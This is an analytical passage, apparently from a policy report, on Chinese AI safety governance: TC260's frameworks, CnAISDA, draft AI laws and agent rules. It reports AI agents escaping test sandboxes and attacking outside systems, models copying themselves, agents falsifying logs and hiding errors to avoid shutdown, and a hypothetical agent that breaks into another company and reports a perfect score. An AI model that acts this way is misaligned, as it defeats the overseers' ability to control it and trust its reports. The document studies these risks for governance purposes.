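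For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre ahead of unnamed research institutes and companies. Both bodies belong to the regulator. OhmyNews reports 26 contributing organisations. Such lists show who could have influenced the text, but not which organisation shaped a particular sentence or whether a contributor's expertise was in, for example, telecoms or deceptive models.

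By the time of version 3.0, people who worry about catastrophic risk had a regular place in the committee. Zhou Bowen chaired its working group on AI safety, and Concordia AI reported that it had joined the group. Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory had also begun to test models for self-replication, which version 1.0 had described only as a possibility. Its researchers divided the behaviour into four stages: noticing that something is wrong, deciding to copy oneself, making the copy, and checking that it has achieved its purpose. They put 21 models into situations such as a sudden overload or a cut in their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled copying, according to AI Safety in China. Because the situations gave the models a reason to copy themselves, the result is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it gives regulators a specific behaviour to test for.

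Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was meant mainly for a domestic audience. It came with an official English translation and referred to Xi's international initiative, but TC260 released it at a domestic event a week before China presented a different AI proposal at the UN. Version 1.0 had also already led to domestic standards, including ones on labelling AI-generated content that are now in force. Version 3.0 was probably meant mainly for a domestic audience too, though diplomats used it almost at once. The day after its release, reporters asked the foreign ministry about American researchers who feared that AI could kill everyone. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that the spokesman Guo Jiakun cited the new framework in his reply.

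### The link to expert warnings

Self-replication and power seeking were both among the red lines that Chinese and foreign scientists drew in Beijing in March 2024, six months before version 1.0. But the red lines cannot have been TC260's first source for self-replication, because the committee had already listed it among long-term risks in its February 2024 document on generative AI. One possible earlier source is the October 2023 paper that Andrew Yao and Xue Lan wrote with foreign colleagues, which described AI systems copying themselves to other servers. The drafters could equally have drawn on the foreign research behind that paper.

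Concern about AI self-awareness, which was not one of the red lines, has a longer history in China. In 2021, Liu and colleagues treated uncontrollable consciousness as a source of danger. Version 1.0 therefore seems to combine an older Chinese worry with newer ideas from technical safety research.

Version 1.0's proposal to register AI systems above a threshold of "computing and reasoning capacities" is close to what the scientists wanted at Ditchley and in Beijing. But the CAC already made companies register generative AI services, and American and European rule-makers had already set computing-power thresholds for extra duties. The scientists' more unusual demands, such as a safety case before development continues or a third of research budgets for safety and ethics, would have been much better evidence of influence, but the drafters left them out.

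The closest match in version 3.0 is with Zheng Nanning's 2025 warning that self-improving AI could exceed human forecasts and control. The preface also starts from self-improvement and raises forecasts and control in the same order. Other wording came more clearly from the leadership. The principle on preventing loss of control contains Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and ends with the sixteen-character phrase on human control from the 2021 ethical norms. That phrase came from the science ministry's expert committee and reached a technical committee under another agency, most likely because Xi had adopted it in between.

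Events may explain the timing of version 3.0 better than any essay or signed statement. In Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, Brian Tse says Beijing is paying more attention because of jumps in capability, the automation of AI development and high-profile incidents. He also says Beijing treats AI as closer to electricity or the car than to a "god-in-a-box". The new framework fits that description, since it treats models that do not follow instructions much as it treats insecure software.

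Several years of expert argument most likely still shaped the framework's treatment of loss of control, with the incidents of 2026 adding urgency. An agent's escape from a test can look like an ordinary configuration error, and people who had read the research on deception and power seeking were better prepared to see it as more than that. We would need drafts or minutes from TC260 to tell whose arguments influenced the framework.

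### Wang Lihong's remarks

Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, discussed these incidents at a press conference on 1 September 2026, two weeks before the release of version 3.0. She listed five AI risks. According to Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), she said that leaps in models' abilities had upset the traditional approach to security and that an "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险) had emerged. She referred to recent cases at several large technology companies in which agents bypassed their sandboxes during safety tests and attacked real production systems elsewhere. She said the risk called for great vigilance.

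Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* gave English readers a milder version of her warning, referring to "model-control risks" instead of the extreme risk. People who read only the English-language press would underestimate the official concern she had expressed.

Her other four risks were unreliable algorithms, agents that attackers could turn into spying tools or weapons, misuse, and "technological hegemony". Under misuse she listed illegal content first, then easier access to sensitive fields such as biology, then job losses. Under hegemony she accused unnamed countries of producing false test reports to discredit other countries' models.

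That accusation could hinder the vigilance she asked for. Chinese developers publish few safety results, so tests by outsiders are among the best sources on how their models behave. In August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had bypassed a British AI Security Institute sandbox, The Straits Times reported. Wang did not say which reports she considered untrue. But if officials are inclined to see foreign findings as smears, they may be slow to investigate a real defect in a Chinese model.

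### What an escape would require of the developer

Suppose a Chinese company tests an unreleased agent on a hacking exercise. The agent is supposed to break into a practice server on a closed network and fetch a file. It discovers that a software-update service is still connected to the internet and uses it to get out of the network. It guesses that another company has the file, breaks into that company's system, copies the file and reports a perfect score. The engineers notice the outside traffic the next morning.

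Version 3.0 describes this almost exactly in its box on unexpected behaviour, but it imposes no duty on the company. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is "not mandatory" and serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. The company might still follow its advice to please the CAC, which is a real incentive in China.

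TC260's emergency-response guidelines of 22 September 2025 offer more of a procedure. They advise AI service providers to set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, contain an incident, notify regulators if it is significant, and review it afterwards. AI Safety in China sees them as an application of ordinary cybersecurity practice to AI. They cover three kinds of incident:

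- Content security incidents involve illegal or harmful output, which includes a model that explains hacking techniques.
- Data security incidents include leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data.
- Cyberattacks include tampering with a model or overloading its service.

The escape fits none of these categories well. The guidelines' cyberattack category covers attacks on an AI system, but in the example an AI system attacked somebody else. The company could perhaps call it a data security incident because the agent copied a file. It would then grade the incident on a four-level scale by the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. One copied file would score low on all three. The scale measures damage already done, but this incident is worrying because of what it revealed about the agent. The guidelines do not mention loss of control,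 though the teams and reporting lines they recommend would be just as useful for handling it.

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued a policy on AI agents with the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* discusses the policy in the context of OpenClaw, an AI agent in which a national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities in two weeks of April. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' autonomous decisions.

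In the example, the company would have failed at discovery, since the engineers only noticed the traffic the next day. To meet the policy's aims, it would have to cut the connection, stop the agent and any copies, and find out how to catch the next attempt sooner. But the policy's full title refers to the "standardized application and innovative development" of agents, and neither Xinhua nor The Straits Times mentions a penalty or a deadline. The policy is a strong signal of what regulators want, but an inspector would struggle to say exactly when a company had violated it.

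The clearest duty in the example comes from general cybersecurity rules, which require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. A break-in at another company could qualify whether a person or an agent carried it out. If the victim noticed nothing and the developer judged the incident minor, the authorities might never hear of it. The October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added an article committing the state to support AI research and improve risk monitoring, but created no new obligations for developers, so such an incident could still go unreported.

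A planned mandatory standard could change this. In July 2026 the Standardization Administration approved a project to write *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications* (智能体应用安全基本要求), which the industry newspaper People's Posts and Telecommunications News called the world's first mandatory national standard on agent security. The CAC is in charge of the project, and China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency team lead the drafting. The drafters are to turn broad red lines into requirements that a laboratory can test, and regulators could then use the standard to decide which products may enter the market.

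The project covers leaked information, permissions that get out of control, misuse of tools, and agents that depart from their user's intention. The last three all occurred in the example. Researchers from China Mobile, one of the lead drafters, and a Beijing university tested ten advanced models as agents in situations where only a harmful act would complete the task. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time. When an agent faced possible shutdown, it sometimes falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. A useful standard would have to include tests for such behaviour and require records that the agent cannot edit. It is not publicly known whether these researchers are involved in the drafting, and China Mobile is so large that they may not be.

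The identity system in version 3.0 could also lead to binding rules. In June 2026 the market regulator announced seven national standards for connecting agents, including standards for identity codes. The Hong Kong news agency etnet reported that the regulator planned to make the identity-code standards mandatory at a suitable time. A mandatory code would help investigators find the developer of an agent that had broken into a system, if the agent had kept its code or left other traces.

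The planned security standard is for agents that companies offer to the public. The agent in the example was still being tested and had no users, so the standard as announced would not apply to it. But the incidents Wang described happened during safety tests, when a developer may deliberately give an agent hacking tools and remove some of its safeguards. To cover such incidents, the drafters would have to extend the standard to laboratory testing, or the CAC would have to write a separate rule for unreleased models.

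## Two expert proposals, a safety institute and an AI law

A rule for unreleased models would require people who can test them and a law that lets officials act on the results. Chinese experts had proposed both long before the incidents of 2026. One group wanted a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and it got a limited version, CnAISDA, in February 2025. Legal scholars have published drafts of a general AI law since 2023. China still had no such law when the legislature's standing committee closed its session on 6 November 2026.

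### Rival bids in 2024

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account of CnAISDA's origins. It found no immediate sign that China might set up an institute until BAAI's conference in June 2024. Several Chinese speakers on a panel there warmed to the idea in reply to comments by Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month.

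In July the Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety/security, and over the following months rumours spread that China would soon set up an official institute. Several groups appeared to be competing for the role. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and new websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

In a speech at the UN in September, Zeng showed a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough equivalent of the foreign institutes. This is a word-for-word translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA later used (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络), so the name and the idea of a network had probably been chosen by then, about five months before the launch.

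China already had several bodies doing the work of an AI safety institute. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, compared them with the British and American institutes, whose main functions were technical research (including testing models), standards and international cooperation. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI worked on all three. TC260 wrote standards, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue Lan leads, focused on international cooperation. Elmgren and Guest thought Peng Cheng Laboratory, which Gao Wen directed, was a less suitable partner for foreigners because of its close links to the Chinese military.

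The government thus had several plausible candidates, and it could not have named one as the national institute without passing over the others.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a Paris AI summit side event hosted by Xue's institute and Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister of foreign affairs who had signed the Beijing red lines, presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign AI safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests a diplomatic purpose. The foreign institutes had formed an international network without China, and CnAISDA could give China a part in their discussions.

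The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) names eight founding institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry

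CCID is an unusual member of the group because it has done little international work on AI policy and works mainly on industrial development, which includes coordinating more than twenty organisations such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might handle administration, or might represent development interests in a group otherwise made up of people interested in safety.

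Every promising partner on Elmgren and Guest's list joined CnAISDA, directly or through its university, except TC260. None of the founders belongs to the CAC either. CnAISDA therefore brought together many of China's leading evaluators and advisers, but not the regulator that issues the binding rules or the committee that drafts its standards. Zhou Bowen now connects CnAISDA to TC260, as one of CnAISDA's listed leaders and the chair of TC260's working group.

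The list of leaders also includes Yao, Xue, Zeng, Wei Kai of CAICT, and Xu Wei, a computer scientist at Tsinghua. Fu was the most prominent spokesperson, although Singer and colleagues found no mention of her on CnAISDA's website.

Fu wrote that the government had supported the creation of CnAISDA. In autumn 2025, Singer, Elmgren and Guest updated their findings in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* and reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, had since confirmed this in public. They still could not say exactly how CnAISDA was connected to the government. They found no dedicated staff, separate budget or website in Chinese, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. The British institute, by comparison, had started with 50 million pounds a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

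The founders seem to have been addressing foreigners, since the institute has no Chinese website and its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

### What the founders proposed

The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris is good evidence that ideas from the scientists' dialogues had reached a body with official support. It calls for scientific consensus on risks and "red lines", and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The scientists had set out their red lines in Beijing eleven months earlier and proposed early-warning thresholds in Venice in September 2024. The dialogues and CnAISDA also had people in common, and Yao's institute hosted the launch.

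The Chinese text is weaker on this point because it calls for early warning (预警) about such systems without mentioning a threshold. An official could meet that request by issuing a report, without saying in advance what level of ability would trigger action. Both versions say the international community should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.

Most of the other proposals are closer to existing Chinese diplomacy. The document puts the UN at the centre of global AI governance and proposes that leading countries help developing ones. It also calls for joint action against terrorists, extremists and organised criminals who use AI, the same groups named in Xi's 2023 initiative.

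Fu also used the launch to defend open models. In an article for the South China Morning Post, she granted that they may be easier to misuse, but disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, arguing that their openness helps people find problems. Outsiders can inspect an open model more thoroughly, but the developer cannot repair every copy, as version 3.0 of TC260's framework later acknowledged, so finding a flaw is less useful.

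### What CnAISDA has done and cannot do

CnAISDA has mainly organised meetings. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, it hosted panels where Chinese and foreign experts discussed AI agents and ways to verify an international agreement. AI Frontiers reports that many in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time. Some companies that had made safety pledges in 2024 renewed them at the conference under CnAISDA's name.

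On 18 July 2026 it held a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people came, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. Yao said the main risks were misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". He and Xu Wei presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a maturity model, a scale for grading safety capability. The organisers reported no joint test or agreement, though participants in a closed meeting might agree to one without announcing it.

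The tests that Yao and the others described belong to the member institutions, which mostly did such work before CnAISDA existed. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a Chinese company's new model could copy itself to outside servers, CnAISDA could bring its members together and warn the foreign institutes, but it has no known power to make the company hand over the model for further tests or delay the release. The British institute cannot ban a model either, but it has its own engineers and testing arrangements with companies.

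For this reason AI Frontiers calls CnAISDA more of an engagement platform than the supervision system the plenum had asked for. Singer and colleagues thought in 2025 that the government had backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, and they expected its real effect to come through the added standing it gave its members at home. That effect is possible but hard to check, because officials were already listening to Yao and Xue.

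Its leaders may also have been ahead of the officials they hoped to persuade. At the July 2026 conference, contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin, a researcher at the Asia Society, that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He concluded in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support, while joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse had better prospects. Two months later TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, which included the examples of models that resisted shutdown. His contacts may have underestimated the interest in loss of control, or the incidents of that summer may have increased it.

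### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a much larger project, might have made CnAISDA redundant. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China supported creating WAICO, provisionally in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that representatives of the founding members, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. WAICO is to be an independent organisation of governments that promotes cooperation on AI and ensures that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

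Xi presented it to the World AI Conference the next day as a response to the Global South's call. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

So far WAICO has not displaced CnAISDA, and the two do different work. Graylin describes WAICO as a project to build infrastructure and skills in developing countries. Its members are states, none of them a major Western democracy. CnAISDA is a group of universities, laboratories and think tanks that talks to foreign safety institutes, most of which are in countries that have not joined WAICO. CnAISDA held its evening meeting two days after the signing, and afterwards its organisers said it would continue to represent China in exchanges with those institutes.

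However, WAICO has already overtaken CnAISDA in political importance. Xi devoted part of a keynote speech to it, foreign ministers and heads of state attended its launch events, and the legislature has ratified its founding agreement. CnAISDA is a network without its own telephone number and has had no comparable political support. If officials have limited time for AI diplomacy, WAICO will probably get more of it because Xi has personally promoted it.

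WAICO and CnAISDA could also overlap. Several of Graylin's Chinese contacts favoured an international standard for safety evaluation, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, and mentioned the UN as a possible host. If WAICO took on the task instead, it would be entering the field CnAISDA's members know best. WAICO's first work programme should show whether it intends to do so.

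### The scholars' draft laws

A few months after the release of ChatGPT, the State Council quietly announced that it would work towards a general AI law, as DigiChina noted in an August 2023 forum on the first prominent expert draft. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote that draft and called it a model law. Legal scholars from several other institutions published a rival version in March 2024.

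The academy's draft includes a principle that people should always be able to supervise and control AI, much like the clause in the 2021 ethical norms. It also has two mechanisms that could have helped enforce this principle. A new national AI authority would keep a "negative list" of sensitive AI products and services, and companies would need a licence for anything on it. Developers of foundation models, the large general models that other products run on, would have extra duties, including oversight by a body made up mainly of outsiders.

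A licence could prevent some disasters that a voluntary framework cannot. If the list included agents that can break into computer networks, the authority could refuse a licence to a company that had no reliable way to stop its agent. But the authority would have to know what to list. Self-driving lorries would be easy to add because their purpose is obvious, whereas a general model may acquire a dangerous ability that nobody looked for. The list would be out of date until somebody tested the model, so the scheme would depend on the kind of testing body that CnAISDA's founders wanted.

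The 2024 draft sets stricter duties for a category it calls "critical AI". This is a common approach in Chinese law, which already gives special protection to critical information infrastructure such as power grids and banks. It suits misuse and accidents in important services, but would help less against a model that causes harm before it is deployed.

Four legal research bodies, three of them at Zhejiang University, released the newest draft in October 2026. Scholars told Caixin that the draft has specific provisions protecting users' rights and also responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many pre-launch procedures, and heavy burdens on smaller firms (*浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界*, roughly "Zhejiang University's Proposed AI Law Is Out: How to Draw Legal Boundaries for AI", 2026).

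These complaints matter for catastrophic risk because the scientists asked in their joint statements for more procedures before launch. A law could satisfy both sides if it cut paperwork for ordinary products and reserved strict tests for a few of the most capable models. A law that simply cut the number of checks would make such tests harder to introduce.

### The official plans

A scholars' draft has no legal standing. The State Council and the legislature's Standing Committee set out their official intentions in the legislative plans they publish every year.

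The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to submit. In 2025 it dropped the draft from its plan and referred only to legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI.

The 2026 plans, which the State Council and the Standing Committee both published on 11 May, are somewhat more ambitious. In *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026) (roughly, "China Proposes Faster Legislation for Healthy AI Development: Experts' Advice"), Legal Daily quotes the State Council's aim to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI. The Standing Committee was more cautious and listed AI as a preparatory item, for which the responsible bodies should do research and drafting, with a review to follow if circumstances allow. The State Council also wants faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply chains,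 so drafters will have to divide their time between these areas and a general law.

Officials also promised speed several times in 2026:

- In March 2026, the justice minister, He Rong, said that research on AI legislation would speed up that year.
- On 31 July, an NDRC spokesperson said that the legislative process for an AI law would accelerate, as reported by Tang (2026), in *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*.

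- On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation that would form the main pillars of the legal system for AI.

The last of these is the strongest, since "basic" (基础性) suggests a law that other AI rules would build on. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI, which could include the testing stage. But she gave no date, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) (roughly, "China to Speed Up Basic, Comprehensive AI Legislation") noted that China still had no national law dedicated to AI. In August, three years after the State Council first announced the law, the foreign ministry had still been talking about speeding up research on such legislation, which suggests that officials were not close to a finished bill.

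Three days after Wang spoke, the Standing Committee passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and amended many others, including the Emergency Response Law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among them. At the same meeting, the committee ratified the WAICO agreement, less than four months after it was signed.

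Officials from the NDRC, whose main job is economic planning, have spoken publicly for both CnAISDA and the AI law. In July, the NDRC's spokesperson mentioned the law while reporting growth of more than 30 per cent in AI-related industries, and in the same statement promised risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A law drafted under the NDRC's influence could include all three measures and still put growth first.

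### The clause in the Cybersecurity Law

While the general AI law was still pending, the legislature added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Under the article, the state supports basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, and promotes training data and computing power. The state is also to improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety/security supervision.

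The article covers only what the state will do, so it gives developers no new duties. It does move AI risk monitoring from plans and speeches into national law, and regulators can cite it when they write more detailed rules. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that the article already gives "trustworthy, reliable and controllable" AI a solid legal basis, but this overstates how well it addresses loss of control.

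### Rules for one field at a time

Zhi defends the delay as a deliberate strategy. He says China first makes small, quick rules for particular fields and will write a single AI law when conditions are ripe. He argues that uses of AI differ so much that a general law might cover them all only by stating empty principles. Meanwhile, court cases and local laws can provide experience for the national one. *AI立法地方探路* (2026) (roughly, "Local AI Laws Scout the Way"), from the magazine Outlook, likewise presents local legislation as a trial run for more forward-looking rules on AI safety.

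Self-driving cars show how well this can work. In August 2026 legislators began reviewing a draft amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law with a dedicated chapter on self-driving cars. The manufacturer or importer would have to deal with any traffic violation that happens while a car is driving itself, and every self-driving car would need accident insurance, according to Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law*. The drafters could be specific because they know what a traffic violation is, who makes the car and roughly what an accident costs.

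The courts fill other gaps. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, citing China's lack of a dedicated AI law. National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* describes articles on copyright, cloned voices, digital copies of dead people and accidents with self-driving cars. Courts can make a careless company pay for such harms, which gives other companies a reason to be careful.

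Neither approach works as well for catastrophic risk. A general-purpose model is used in many fields, so traffic, health and banking regulators could each regulate its use without anyone checking whether it can copy itself. Compensation also requires survivors, a working court and a company with enough money to pay. A developer worth ten billion yuan can lose no more than that, whether a disaster costs ten billion or a trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no additional reason to prevent the larger disaster.

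### Why the network was easier

CnAISDA required no new law and no visible budget. Singer and colleagues explain that a network let the government use existing institutions without favoring one of them. It also placed no binding requirements on Chinese developers that might make them less competitive. The Paris summit also gave the founders a deadline and an audience of foreign governments.

A law based on the scholars' drafts would have to settle questions that the network could leave open. Dai Xin of Peking University told Legal Daily that an AI law should establish who decides each type of question and by what procedure. For a dangerous model, that means naming the office that can stop it, which would give one part of the government power over products that other parts are promoting. Companies would also bear costs. Chinese developers consider the existing rules burdensome, according to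 Graylin, and the Zhejiang scholars addressed such complaints in their draft.

Zhi also wants legislators to wait until they understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the present rules are working. The last two conditions are reasonable for most products. The first suits loss of control poorly, because in 2021 Liu and colleagues feared a system that would improve itself beyond human understanding, and legislators who applied the condition strictly would wait longest to regulate such a system.

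## What helped expert warnings reach policy and what held them back

The government found CnAISDA easier to accept than an AI law because the network required so little of it. That does not explain why official statements about loss of control changed over time, since a warning would have required as little in 2018 as in 2026. In 2018, Tan Tieniu told legislators that fear of robot rule was a misconception. In 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent loss of control.

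### Advisers whom officials already listened to

The best evidence for the influence of senior academics is the reuse of a phrase about keeping AI "always under human control". Xue Lan's committee at the science ministry published it in 2021, Xi used almost the same words in 2023 and the same sixteen characters in 2026, and TC260 then included them in its risk framework. Because the committee belonged to a ministry, officials could reuse its wording without judging an argument about superintelligence, an advantage that a scholar outside the advisory system would not have had.

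But senior scientists had this access all along. Gao Wen lectured to the Politburo in 2018, and Tan was as well placed as anyone when he played down loss of control. Prestige gets scientists heard whether or not they are worried about AI, so it cannot explain why their message changed. The message more likely changed because several people who already had access became worried, as Andrew Yao did from about 2020. Prestige also did little to get expensive proposals adopted. Yao is among the most prestigious computer scientists in China, but no known official text has adopted the demand he signed for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

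Paul Triolo, who wrote up the 2026 Shanghai conference with Graylin and colleagues, describes expertise in testing models as another source of influence. Testing an advanced model properly requires access to its training system, intermediate versions and internal activity, and most people who know how to use these train such models themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has such people, and regulators need help from people like them to turn "prevent loss of control" into a laboratory test, whereas in 2018 there was little to test. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand a company's model before release or that its findings automatically affect official approval.

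### A place in emergency planning

Officials could respond to warnings that AI might escape control through the departments and procedures China already had for epidemics, industrial accidents and natural disasters. They did not have to found an agency or settle whether machines could be conscious. The Party's 2024 plenum placed AI safety alongside these dangers, and the emergency plan of February 2025 added AI risks to those that authorities should monitor.

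It is unclear how much treating AI as a public security issue helped the experts. The Party's guide to the plenum justified AI regulation by citing jobs, privacy and ethics, but did not mention loss of control. Officials may have placed AI under public security for those reasons and realized only later that the scientists' concern about losing control of AI also fit there.

Emergency planning only partly fits what the scientists who signed the joint statements asked for. Emergency planners learn from repeated accidents. After a chemical plant explodes, inspectors find the faulty valve and make other plants replace theirs. The scientists feared an event after which nobody could make such a correction, so they wanted developers to prove safety before release and sometimes before training. Officials have adopted their advice on preparing for emergencies much more readily than their advice on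 requiring proof of safety beforehand. TC260's 2025 guidelines on AI incidents, for example, grade an incident by the damage already done.

### Foreign summits and escaped agents

Foreign summits gave Chinese officials deadlines for stating a position. Xi announced his AI governance initiative two weeks before the 2023 British summit, and CnAISDA first appeared alongside the 2025 Paris summit. The Party's study guide cited the British summit as a reason to regulate AI in China.

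The Chinese versions of these warnings are often stronger than the English ones, which suggests that foreign audiences were not the main cause. Wang Lihong's remarks in September 2026 and Xi's Shanghai speech were both somewhat weaker in English. CnAISDA's founding document is an exception, with a firmer English text. Summits probably explain the timing of some Chinese positions and the existence of CnAISDA, but they explain much less of what regulators later wrote for Chinese developers.

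The agent incidents of 2026 affected the argument within China more directly. In 2025 CAICT had given loss of control over AGI medium-low priority because it seemed far off. That reason became weaker, at least for the milder kind of escape, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to CNA, Hugging Face then analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. Chinese officials could therefore take the danger seriously and still present Chinese models as part of the defence.

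Xi raised loss of control at the Politburo in January, and in May three agencies listed it among the risks of AI agents, so the July break-in cannot have started the change. It did give regulators an example, and within two months Wang and TC260's new framework had both used recent cases of this kind.

### Development as a form of security

Chinese policy advisers often answer calls for caution with a Party saying that Sheehan reported in 2024: failing to develop is the greatest threat to security (不发展是最大的不安全). Much of the saying's appeal comes from the word *anquan*, which means both "security" and "safety". The saying is plausible as a claim about national security, since a country with weak AI may be unable to protect its power grid from a rival with strong AI. But it is wrong about the safety of AI systems, because not building a system removes the risk of losing control of it. People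 who use the saying to dismiss research on control are applying a claim about security to safety without justifying it.

Even as a claim about national security, the saying counts only against safeguards that slow development, and officials have accepted delays. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and several launched major products once the rules took effect in August. ChatGPT had been available abroad since the previous November, so the government let companies lose time in a field where China was already behind, for the sake of rules that mainly concerned content. The saying therefore looks more like an argument people use against burdens they think unnecessary than a fixed limit on regulation.

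The push for growth grew stronger after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled leading American systems. Later that year, the State Council adopted a plan to spread AI applications across 90 per cent of large parts of the economy within five years (Singer, 2025). Local incentives also favour growth. Graylin reports that regional leaders have to show results in jobs, business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A mayor who delays a local company's model does worse on the first three, and gets no credit for social stability if the delay prevents an accident.

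R1 could also have had the opposite effect. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the balance between control and growth has moved in cycles since 2017, depending on how Chinese leaders see the country's technological strength and economic position. After R1 these considerations conflicted, because greater confidence in Chinese technology gave leaders more freedom to restrict it, while a weak economy still gave them reason to promote it.

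Safety appears to have stayed on the agenda despite the priority given to growth. The revised emergency plan, Xi's remarks to the Politburo about unprecedented risks, and version 2.0 of TC260's framework all came out within eight months of R1. None of them imposed a costly duty on developers to prevent loss of control. Growth seems to have limited what officials would ask companies to spend on safety more than which risks officials would mention.

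### Rules built for content

The CAC's early rules taught companies and officials what a safety check normally looks like.

- The rules on recommendation algorithms, published at the end of 2021, made providers whose services could sway public opinion register their algorithms and assess their own *anquan*. Users gained the right to switch off personalised recommendations.
- The deep synthesis rules of 2022 required conspicuous labels on synthetic images, voices and video.
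- The draft rules on generative AI of April 2023 demanded that both training data and output be "true and accurate", as Sheehan noted. No developer of a language model could guarantee that, and the final version in July asked for effective measures to improve accuracy.

The final 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. This exemption makes sense for a content regulator, because a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use cannot spread rumours. But it means the rules do not cover development, the stage at which agents escaped from their tests in 2026.

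The tests differ as well. An examiner can check for banned content by putting a few thousand questions to a model and counting the bad answers. Checking for loss of control requires giving the model tools and a long task, watching what it does, and finding out whether its behavior changes when the task looks like a test. A company can pass the content check by filtering the model's answers, but the filter won't stop an agent from copying itself.

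The political motive behind the content rules is unlikely to fade. Chan describes policymakers who fear deepfakes of their leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and a mass movement that could topple the Party. Chatbots are already a security problem for officials with these fears.

China's content rules have probably delayed attention to loss of control, but also made it easier to impose a duty to address it later. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, points out that regulators built compulsory registration and testing to protect their information controls, then used the same tools to label AI-generated content, regulate companion chatbots and start on safeguards for agents. In his view, they did this without dramatically slowing innovation. If the CAC decided that every agent must pass a shutdown test, it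 would already have a filing system, a standards committee and the power to withhold approval.

### Competing agencies and scarce chips

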